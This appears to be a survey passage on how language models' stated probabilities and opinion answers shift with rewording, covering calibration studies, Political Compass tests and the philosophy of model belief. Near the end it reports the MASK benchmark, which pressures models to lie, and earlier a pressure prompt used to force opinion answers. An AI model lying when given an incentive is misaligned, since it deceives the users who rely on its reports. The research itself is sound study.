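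Averaging q₀ with 1 − q₁ forces the two answers to agree. If a model gives a claim q₀ = 0.9 and its opposite q₁ = 0.3, the corrected probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The corrected squared error is lower than the average for the two wordings by δ²/4, where δ is the difference between q₀ and 1 − q₁. If the claim is true, the original squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, and the corrected error is 0.04, still worse than the 0.01 from the better wording. The correction helps someone who doesn't know which wording to trust, but it takes two calls to the model.

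### Stated probabilities and repeated runs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared two prompts that ask for the probability that a patient has a condition, such as structural heart disease. The second prompt repeated the first and added that the answer would be scored by its squared difference from the true outcome. They used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and ran each case five times.

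They report how much answers varied when the standard prompt was repeated, and the root mean square difference between answers to the two prompts. These figures can't be compared directly. If two independent answers each have a standard deviation of s, the variance of their difference is s² + s², so they typically differ by s × √2 even when the wording has no effect. The third column below gives s × √2.

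| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Difference expected from noise | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.218 |
| Average | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.123 |

Noise alone would be expected to produce an average difference of about 0.136, so the observed 0.123 is no evidence that the second prompt changed the answers, even though it exceeds the deviation of 0.097. The 0.136 figure suits the method because Yamin and colleagues compare one run of each prompt. Averaging five runs of each prompt before comparing them would have removed much of the noise.

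Llama's difference of 0.218 is well above the 0.136 expected from noise, and removing that noise leaves √(0.218² − 0.136²), or about 0.17. The effect is clearest on the diabetes cases, where Llama's answers had a standard deviation of 0.040 between repeats but differed by 0.252 between prompts. On heart disease, the difference expected from noise is 0.225, almost as much as the observed 0.240.

The baseline is questionable, however, because in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, the difference between prompts is smaller than the deviation for a single prompt. Independent runs should produce this result only by chance, since the squared difference includes the variance of both prompts. Either the paired runs were not independent, or the reported deviation includes something besides noise between repeats. If the deviation is too high, it could mask a modest effect in GPT-5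 and DeepSeek-R1.

The second prompt also does more than reword the question, because its mention of scoring gives the model a reason to be careful. This shouldn't change an honest answer, since someone who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 minimizes their expected squared error by stating 0.7. Llama's shift might be a response to the mention of scoring, so it doesn't show how the model would react to a synonymous phrase.

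### How round numbers turn small shifts into jumps

Models use only some of the numbers they could give. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. Jhang also measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability, over the first token of a number when two OpenAI models reasoned before giving one estimate. It averaged 0.90 bits for one model and 0.68 for the other. An even choice between two numbers has an entropy of 1 bit, so the models had usually narrowed their answer to one or two numbers by the time they wrote it.

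Suppose a model behaves as if it has an underlying estimate and rounds it to the nearest ten. A synonym that moves the estimate from 74% to 76% changes the answer from 70% to 80%, while one that moves it from 71% to 73% leaves the answer at 70%. A real model doesn't actually round this way, but a near-tie between the tokens "70" and "80" has the same result at temperature zero.

Rounding doesn't necessarily make the average change larger. If the underlying estimates are spread evenly and rewording raises each by d, then a share d/g of the answers will change on a scale with steps of g. Each of those answers moves by g, so

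average change = (d/g) × g = d,

root mean square change = √((d/g) × g²) = √(d × g).

If a rewording shifts the underlying estimate by 2 points and the model answers in steps of 10, four answers in five stay the same and the fifth jumps by 10 points. The average change is 2 points, but the root mean square is about 4.5. Someone who tries a single example will therefore probably see either no change or a large jump. Measures based on squared differences, like the one Yamin and colleagues use, give extra weight to the jumps.

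Numbers that span several tokens can change even more. A model writing out a population generates the leading digits first. If two options for those digits are almost equally likely, a synonym in the prompt can switch which one the model picks and change the answer by millions.

Jhang had models list five estimates instead of one, with weights that add up to 1, then took the weighted average. This is a written version of the probability-weighted score that doesn't require access to token probabilities. In all 15 set-ups, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale fell, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. But in most set-ups the averages also responded less to new evidence, in one case by 13.7 points. Jhang did not test whether the averages vary less when synonyms are swapped into the prompt.

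The experiment also tested a small change of phrase that alters the meaning, introducing new information with "Here is something else you learned" in some prompts and "Someone said that" in others. Hearsay deserves less weight, and in 13 of the 15 set-ups the models' probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less after it. That difference is at most about two steps for a model that answers in multiples of 5, so a single pair of answers can't show whether the model is responding to the difference in meaning or only to the change in wording. Jhang could detect the effect because each set-up covered at least 120 pairs of statements.

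### Reading token probabilities instead

Token probabilities don't have to be round numbers. Instead of asking for the probability of rain, an experimenter can ask whether it will rain and look at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. Sun and Zhang define a measure of this kind for a choice between fixed options:

b(j) = P(j) / Σ P(k),

where P(j) is the probability of option j at the token that settles the choice, and the sum covers all the options. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.56 and "No" has 0.24, b is 0.70 for "Yes". Sun and Zhang call this "model belief", but they take no position on whether models have beliefs.

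They prove that the average of b over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model chooses that option, if the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Each run therefore gives more information than the choice alone. In their experiment on simulated shoppers, this cut the computation needed for accurate estimates by a factor of up to 20. The equality doesn't hold at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

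The measure b describes how likely the model is to choose a word, while a stated probability is a number the model produces when someone asks for one. The two aren't guaranteed to match. Sun and Zhang's proof also assumes a fixed prompt, so it doesn't show that b stays the same when the wording changes.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates how rewording a prompt could change which phrase a model is more likely to use. A model assessing a patient might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, then 0.20 and 0.40 after the rewording. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their combined probability is still 0.60. Dixon therefore adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then uses a formula fitted to cases with known probabilities to convert the totals into estimates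 for the possible states of the world.

Dixon found that probability estimates were fairly steady under paraphrase. The tests covered GPT-4.1-mini and a model listed as GPT-4.0-mini, apparently GPT-4o-mini, on 24 scenarios with two repeats each. After a paraphrase, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for the first model and 100% for the second. This is the best evidence here that rewording can leave a probability nearly unchanged, though staying within a margin is a looser standard than giving the same number. The models still responded to changes in content, since their estimates moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of repeats, respectively, when Dixon changed a piece of evidence to contradict the rest.

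Reordering the prompt had more effect than paraphrasing it. When the evidence came before the definitions of the possible states, only 70.8% and 81.3% of the estimates stayed within the margin.

The uncertainty in the models' word probabilities had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty about the state of the world until Dixon applied the fitted formula, which raised the correlation to 0.74. A model's unadjusted probability of "Yes" may therefore be a poor estimate of how likely the event is.

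Dixon also compared token probabilities with stated ones on 200 short market commentaries, which the models had to classify as showing, for example, a high or low appetite for risk. Token probabilities pointed to the right category 88.5% of the time, against 81.5% for stated probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points. This favours token probabilities for accuracy, but it doesn't show that they vary less with wording, because Dixon's paraphrase test did not include stated probabilities.

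## Opinion and values questions in paraphrase

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a test of rewording can only compare a model's answers with one another. Some researchers conclude that the opinions models express shift with the phrasing, while others find them largely consistent. Their conclusions differ more than their numbers do because they count changes in different ways.

### 200 questions answered yes, no or neither

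In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education. Each question had an original wording and five paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and the paraphrases, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase and adjusted about 7% of them. The models ran at temperature zero and were told to answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

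The main measure is the consistency rate, which is the share of answers to a question's paraphrases that match the most common answer. A model's score is the average over all questions. The researchers also calculated kappa between the answers to the original questions and those to the paraphrases.

| Model | Consistency rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | About 91% | 0.638 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–91% | 0.642 |
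| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 90% | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 70B | Lower (chart only) | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lower (chart only) | 0.307 |

Even at a rate of 91%, many questions can get more than one answer. With five paraphrases, an average of 0.45 answers per question differ from the most common one. If no question has more than one differing answer, 45% of the questions are affected. If the differing answers are concentrated in as few questions as possible, 15% are affected.

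Kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the others, so the low kappas for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 don't necessarily mean that these models changed their answers much more often. The two models matched each other on 92.9% of the prompts, which would be likely if both answered "Yes" to nearly everything. Claude matched each of the other models on only 33% to 48% of the prompts. It may have chosen "Neither" more often, but Alhetelah and Ahmad don't report how often each model gave each answer.

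A model that answers "Yes" to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) uses a design that would detect this, supplementing three paraphrases of each policy statement with a negated version and an opposite version. A model with a steady opinion should reverse its answer for both of these added versions.

Some of the paraphrases also leave room for a reasonable change of answer. One question appears in these forms, among others:

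- "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?"
- "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?"
- "Should students have the right to attend university without paying tuition fees?"

Someone who wants grants for poorer students and fees for richer ones could say no to the first version and yes to the second. The researchers also don't report running any prompt more than once, so some of the changes may be noise. They conclude that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and reasoning design affect stability more than size does, but they give a size only for Llama 3, so the experiment can't support that comparison.

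### The Political Compass in ten wordings

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give an example of a changed answer in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition, and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Alhetelah and Ahmad print no example of an answer that changed.

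The proposition comes from the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire with 62 propositions. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

Röttger and colleagues changed the opening question in ten ways and kept the propositions and answer options the same. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now old. The table shows, for each model, the two wordings that produced the most different positions.

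| Model | Opening question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | What is your perspective on … | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How do you perceive … | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | How do you perceive … | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | State your opinion on … | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model's position moved about three points on the compass, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. These shifts compare the two most extreme of ten wordings for each model, so a typical rewording would move the scores less. "Perceive" gave the more left-wing of the two results for Mistral but the less left-wing for GPT-3.5, so no single correction for that word would work for both models. Both models still scored as left and libertarian under all ten wordings.

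Mistral gave contradictory answers to different wordings of 14 of the 62 propositions (23%), and GPT-3.5 did so for 23 (37%). Both shares fall within the range of 15% to 45% implied by DeepSeek's consistency rate of 91%. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the overlap shows how papers can present similar results as either stability or instability.

### Forced answers

Most of these models would not have picked an option without pressure. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the four options but didn't insist on a choice, GPT-3.5 chose one for only one of the 62 propositions. Three other OpenAI models and Zephyr never did. Mistral 7B chose one most often, for 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 argued both sides.

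To get usable answers for the paraphrase test, the researchers told the models that they had to pick an option "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 then complied 98% of the time. Its scores on the compass show what it picks when pressed to choose. If it had no strong tendency either way, a small change in wording could easily change its choice.

In another experiment, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post, and still told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions under multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format made the models more likely to agree with a proposition regardless of its content. Wording still affected the free-text answers. Across ten versions of the request, Mistral gave contradictory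 answers on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that prompt format had large effects on bigger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, ran each prompt three times at temperature zero and averaged the results. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, but didn't test synonyms. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

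Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked the model, at temperature 1, to compare lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had four options with no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" every time once they added that option. The forced answers could still reflect a slight tendency, but they can't show how strong it is, and a reader who saw only them would probably overestimate it.

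Option order alone can make a model appear to hold a political position. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, calculated that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass would get an economic score of 0 and a social score of 4.36, which is clearly authoritarian. They therefore averaged over reversed versions of the options, so that always picking the first option gives a score of zero on both axes.

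### The case for consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They report that large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, were about as consistent across paraphrases as the people who took the same survey. They tested GPT-4o and several open models on 8,000 questions about more than 300 topics, in four languages. Their paraphrases were probably better than most, because two of the researchers read all the English ones and found that only three of the 657 on controversial topics changed the meaning.

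The study compared the probabilities of the answer options rather than the answers that greedy decoding would give. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for a complete reversal. If rewording lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.45, its answer at temperature zero changes to "no", but the divergence is only 0.007. The human participants gave answers without probabilities, so a person who switched from yes to no counted as a complete reversal. This makes the models look steadier relative to people than a comparison of answers alone would.

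A model can also get a perfect score on this measure by giving "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each under every wording. This may partly explain why base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots, were generally more consistent than the chat versions.

Other evidence suggests that the general direction of a model's answers is fairly stable. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted for or against parliamentary motions under synonymous instructions. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, but their overall ideological positions remained stable. According to a 2024 study by Rozado, cited in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), models' political leanings keep the same direction across different questionnaires.

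There is less evidence on personality tests. Moore and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shu and colleagues that found large effects from changes as small as an extra space at the end of a question, but the study covered only models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### What explains the different findings

Part of the explanation is decoding. Debevc and colleagues split the variance in a model's political score into two parts:

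total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings.

Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 under five wordings and 0.4 under five others. If the program samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.24 comes from variation within each wording and 0.01 from differences between wordings. At temperature zero, the model always agrees under the first five wordings and always disagrees under the others. The total variance is still 0.25, but all of it comes from differences between wordings.

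Debevc and colleagues saw this shift in real models. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass with 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and other features. In the larger models, lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly the same, but more of it came from differences between prompts. The effect was strong in Qwen and slight in Gemma. For the same model, greedy decoding therefore tends to make opinions look more sensitive to wording than Moore and colleagues' probabilities do.

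Consistency also depends on the topic. Moore and colleagues found that chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving than on contested ones such as euthanasia. Röttger and colleagues found that the contradictions were concentrated in a subset of propositions, and that the models answered others the same way under every wording. A questionnaire of divisive propositions will therefore produce more changed answers than one about everyday subjects.

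Differences between models explain only part of the variation in consistency. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on more than a third of the compass propositions but was among the highly stable models in the test with parliamentary motions. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the task probably mattered too, since a motion makes a specific proposal and many compass propositions are sweeping generalisations.

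Reasoning before answering may make scores less sensitive to the prompt. When Debevc and colleagues turned on Qwen 3's reasoning mode, the spread of scores across prompts typically fell by 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic one. But the average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left. The two modes used different temperatures and length limits, which could explain some of the difference.

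Answer format has the clearest support of these explanations. When Röttger and colleagues switched from multiple choice to free text, keeping the models and propositions the same, the majority answer reversed on about a third of the propositions.

### When "model X leans left" holds up

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models, including GPT-5.2, the newest model in these experiments. They reworded the propositions by machine-translating them into German and back, which changed the English wording of 53 of the 62. For four of the five models, the English economic score moved 0.91 to 2.47 points to the right.

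These shifts may overstate the effect of wording, since translation can change a proposition's meaning. The researchers averaged four runs of each version, but they ran the two versions in separate sessions at a temperature of 0.5. They don't attribute the shifts to wording alone.

Answers to the original and reworded propositions had a correlation of 0.92, but small changes in the same direction can still add up to a shift of two points. According to Debevc and colleagues, moving from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition changes the score by an average of 1.11 points, or roughly 0.37 per step. Two or three one-step changes are therefore enough to move the score by 0.9, and about seven among the 18 economic propositions are enough to move it by 2.5.

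With the original English wording, GPT-5.2 had an economic score of −5.71 and Mistral Large had −4.87. These numbers could support two headlines:

- **"GPT-5.2 leans left."** The claimed difference is 5.71 points from the centre. Even the largest shift, 2.47 points, would leave the model at −3.24, so the headline survives.
- **"GPT-5.2 is further left than Mistral Large."** The claimed difference is only 0.84 points. If rewording moved GPT-5.2 by 2.47 points and Mistral by 0.91, their scores would be −3.24 and −3.96, and Mistral would be further left.

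The second headline would survive if rewording moved both models by the same amount. What matters for a comparison is how much the gap between the models varies. If each model's score has a standard deviation of s across wordings, and the two models' scores have a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the gap = s × √(2 − 2ρ).

Suppose s is 1 point. If the models' scores vary independently across wordings, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.41, so wording alone could easily produce a difference of 0.84. If ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.63, and averaging over ten wordings reduces it to 0.20, which would make a difference of 0.84 convincing. Researchers ranking models should therefore give them all the same wordings and compare the scores wording by wording.

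Even when the evidence supports saying that a model "leans left", the lean is relative to the questionnaire's zero point. Debevc and colleagues note that the test dates from 2001 and that its centre need not match average opinion in any country today. A model can also score near zero without responding to the propositions at all. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored close to the centre, but its answers pointed left and right equally often, as random answers would.

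## Whether varying answers can express one belief

To say that a model leans left, or that it thinks rain is 70% likely, is to treat its answers as reports of a belief. Sensitivity to wording gives sceptics an argument against doing so:

1. A belief concerns what a question means, so it should stay the same when a synonym replaces a word in the question.
2. The number a model states can change when only a synonym has changed.
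3. A number that reports a belief changes only when the belief changes.
4. So the number doesn't report a belief.

The conclusion depends on step 3, which is easy to overlook. Even if the conclusion holds, a model could still have a belief that its stated numbers don't reflect, just as a room has a temperature even when an unreliable thermometer gives two different readings in it.

| Reply to the sceptic | Step it rejects |
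|---|---|
| Beliefs only have to be roughly consistent | 1 |
| A synonym can lead the model to reason differently and reach a different belief | 1 |
| The two wordings carry different hints, so they aren't really synonyms | 2 |
| A thin margin can change the number while the belief stays put | 3 |
| A belief is a pattern across many answers, which no single number reports exactly | 3 |
| The number is a bad report, but the model may still have a belief | None |

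### Conditions for having a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for something inside a language model to count as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it obeys logic and probability, and it stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
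- Uniformity: it takes the same form across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

The sceptic's first step is part of the coherence requirement, under which a model should have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" as about "the dog is to the left of the cup". But Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four requirements come in degrees, and that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. On their account, a model whose answers vary a little between synonymous phrasings has a slightly less belief-like state.

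They also apply the requirements to the model's internal representations rather than its written answers, so a changed number doesn't by itself show incoherence. In the counting experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number in the hidden state was the correct 10 under two phrasings, but the model wrote 14 after one of them. This is a small example of step 3 failing.

Stability under rewording isn't enough for belief either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model could track whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and that record would be just as stable across paraphrases as a record of whether the sentence is true. They therefore also want evidence that the model uses the record. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If changing its internal record of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model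 was using that record to give its advice.

Other researchers look only at behaviour. The philosopher Schwitzgebel uses "belief\*" for belief without a commitment to consciousness. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt his behavioural condition that a model should consistently give the same answer, or one similar in content, when asked about the matter directly. They tested whether models that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also agreed that blackbirds have wings. The models ran at temperature zero and answered each question once, so the test measured consistency between related claims and didn't cover synonymous phrasings. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering gives only a narrow view of what a model believes.

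The condition also doesn't specify how often answers must agree to count as consistent. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure this, using agreement across paraphrases as one sign of belief. Models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, scored below 70%, and the researchers concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". The researchers also edited a model's parameters to change its answer to one question, then checked whether its answers to paraphrases changed too. This test can show whether a model uses the same stored information to answer both wordings.

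Low agreement between answers could also mean that the model has no beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because it has no beliefs. Inconsistent answers alone can't show which description fits a model. Hofweber and colleagues argue that it depends partly on training. On their account, if a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states serve to match that text, contradictions included, so they aren't beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers can make those states aim at truth, and they can then be beliefs that ought to be coherent.

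### Confidence that the methods may not track

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, accept much of the sceptic's case against the number but do not deny that models have beliefs. They find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence in a claim, because credences might explain abilities such as spatial reasoning, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They mainly doubt the common ways of measuring credences, which could all give wrong answers even if models have credences.

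One way to measure a model's credence is to ask how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that the program chooses the reply at random from several possible ones, so whether the reply matches the model's actual credence is partly luck. Temperature zero largely removes this randomness.

Another method is to ask a question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, the experimenter infers a confidence of about 95%. Keeling and Street warn that the result depends on the temperature, a setting the user chooses that has nothing to do with what the model has learned. They suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no restriction on which tokens the program can draw.

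Estimating a model's confidence from how often it gives the same answer works badly at temperature zero. A model that only slightly favours "Yes" would give that answer in every run, so its estimated confidence in "Yes" would be 100%. If a synonym made the model slightly favour "No" instead, the estimate would fall to 0%.

The remaining method is to read the probabilities of the answer tokens. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim much as Sun and Zhang define "model belief". They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", counting equivalents such as "indeed". Because they fix the question's wording, each claim gets one credence, even if the model would answer a paraphrase differently.

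Keeling and Street reject formulas of this kind for two reasons. First, the formulas leave out replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Second, models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so a formula that relies on one of these questions favours that wording arbitrarily.

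Averaging over many wordings might solve this problem. Keeling and Street mention a version of this idea in a footnote, but they say it would need a separate explanation of why the resulting number should track the model's credence. Using more wordings makes an average more precise, but that alone doesn't make it a measure of confidence.

### One hidden state behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer a way to test whether a model's answers fit together as if they came from a belief. They assume that any one answer expresses a belief only imperfectly. If a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should predict its answers to many questions about it. No single number will predict them if the answers don't fit together.

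They tested this with 500 cases from each of three kinds of problem:

- deciding whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease;
- judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf;
- forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

Nine models took part, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, in the form of a number, a choice among five ranges, or a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 set the same four decision rules in three ways. For example, these three instructions should lead to the same choice:

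- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide on a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide on screening when missing a sick patient costs twice as much as testing a healthy one.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt j, they assume that

log-odds of choosing yes = α(j) + β(j) × log-odds of z,

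where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and β(j) must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each prompt has its own α and β, which together determine the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

Suppose this tipping point is 20% for a screening prompt and β is 2. A model recommends screening about 17% of the time if z is 10%, half the time if z is 20%, and about 75% of the time if z is 30%. For the prompt that asks for a numerical probability, the researchers assume the stated number varies randomly around z.

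These restrictions matter because a flexible enough formula could fit any set of answers using one number. The restrictions follow from earlier work by Yamin and colleagues on how someone who roughly maximises expected benefit should act on a belief. Smolin and Wilder's predictions did not improve when they allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve. That is good evidence that one number captures most of what the answers have in common.

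### What an AUC above 0.90 measures

To test their predictions, Smolin and Wilder first fitted the formulas to part of the data. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They measured success with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For yes-or-no answers, this is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the model said yes has a higher predicted chance of yes than a randomly chosen case in which it said no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

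Suppose a model recommends screening for two patients, with predicted chances of 0.9 and 0.6, and advises against it for two others, with predicted chances of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four pairs with one patient from each group. The patient recommended for screening has the higher predicted chance in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

Smolin and Wilder report AUCs above 0.90 for the most capable models. They also use the concordance index, a version of AUC that covers answers with more than two values, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 for highly capable models. Weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions also worked for decision framings and kinds of problem that the researchers had not used to fit the formulas.

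An AUC of 0.90 measures how well some of the model's answers predict the others, not whether the answers are true. A simple risk calculator that gave each patient a score and applied a cut-off could also achieve a high AUC. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They claim that describing capable models as having beliefs is useful for predicting what they do.

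### Why a stated probability can be a good measurement

Smolin and Wilder then checked how much of this predictive success was possible with only the model's stated probability. They compared how far each set of predictions rose above chance:

(concordance using the stated probability alone − 0.5) / (concordance using all other answers − 0.5).

If the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.92 and the stated probability alone gave 0.88, the ratio of their margins above the chance level of 0.5 would be 0.38/0.42, or about 90%. For the best models the real figure was above 90%, so the stated probability is a fairly good measurement in the sense that the other answers add little to it. For weak models the stated probability was clearly worse.

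This result counts against the strong form of the sceptic's conclusion, that a stated number is no evidence of a belief. But the method sets the scale of z by assuming that the stated probability is right on average. If a different wording raised every stated number by ten points, the estimates of z would rise too, and the tipping points for decisions would shift to match. The AUC might not change, because it depends only on the ranking. The method therefore can't establish which of two wordings gives the model's true degree of belief.

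Weaker models also show how one belief could produce conflicting answers. Their tipping points differed between framings that should have been equivalent, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another framing. Their answers still rose and fell with z. Smolin and Wilder conclude that these models may have degrees of belief but not translate them consistently into decisions. The framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

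A synonym might have the same effect as a framing. Suppose z is 22% under two wordings of a screening question, but the tipping point is 20% under one and 25% under the other. A model that answers directly at temperature zero would recommend screening after the first wording and advise against it after the second, even though its belief hasn't changed.

### Synonyms and single cases remain untested

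Smolin and Wilder didn't test this possibility. Their 16 prompts set different tasks, each in a single wording, and every model ran at temperature 1. The experiment doesn't show how far a synonym moves any particular answer, but it does show that answers can agree across much larger changes than a synonym. That makes it less likely that a model has no belief at all when its answers vary with small changes of phrase.

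The AUC is a poor guide to single cases because it measures how well a model ranks many cases. If a model puts three patients' risks at 5%, 30% and 70%, and a rewording changes the middle figure to 40%, the patients' order and the AUC stay the same. But if the cut-off is 33.3%, the rewording moves the middle patient from below it to above it.

The 16 prompts about each patient also share most of their text, including a profile that uses phrases such as "self-reported hypertension". If replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" raised all 16 answers together, the estimate of z would rise too, and the answers would be as consistent with each other as before. Agreement between tasks therefore can't reveal sensitivity to wording in the text they share.

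Another experiment bears on the sceptic's first step. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per problem, then state a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same piece of reasoning.

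This suggests that a model partly forms its view of a case while reasoning about it. At temperature zero, each wording leads to one explanation, and a synonym can change which one. The model may then hold a different belief in each conversation and report each one accurately. But in that case, "the model believes that Jamie is probably a werewolf" would be true of one conversation and perhaps false of the next.

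### How the MASK benchmark decides that a model has a belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying by language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so they also need to know what the models believe. For each of 1,500 examples, they give the model a reason to say something false about a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and separately ask about the same fact in neutral terms.

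The researchers ask the neutral question three times. If the fact has only two possible values, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. A language model converts each reply into a value, and the researchers attribute a belief to the tested model only if all the values agree. If the values conflict, or if the tested model doesn't know, they record the example as "no belief" and it can't count as a lie.

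Ren and colleagues plot the share of answers that pass but don't list exact rates. They report that the share rises with model size. Their accuracy results set a lower limit on how often a model has a recognised belief, because an accurate answer requires a belief that matches the truth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate 82% of the time, so it must have had a recognised belief in at least 82% of the examples scored for accuracy. For the very small Llama 3.2 1B, the lower limit is only 23%.

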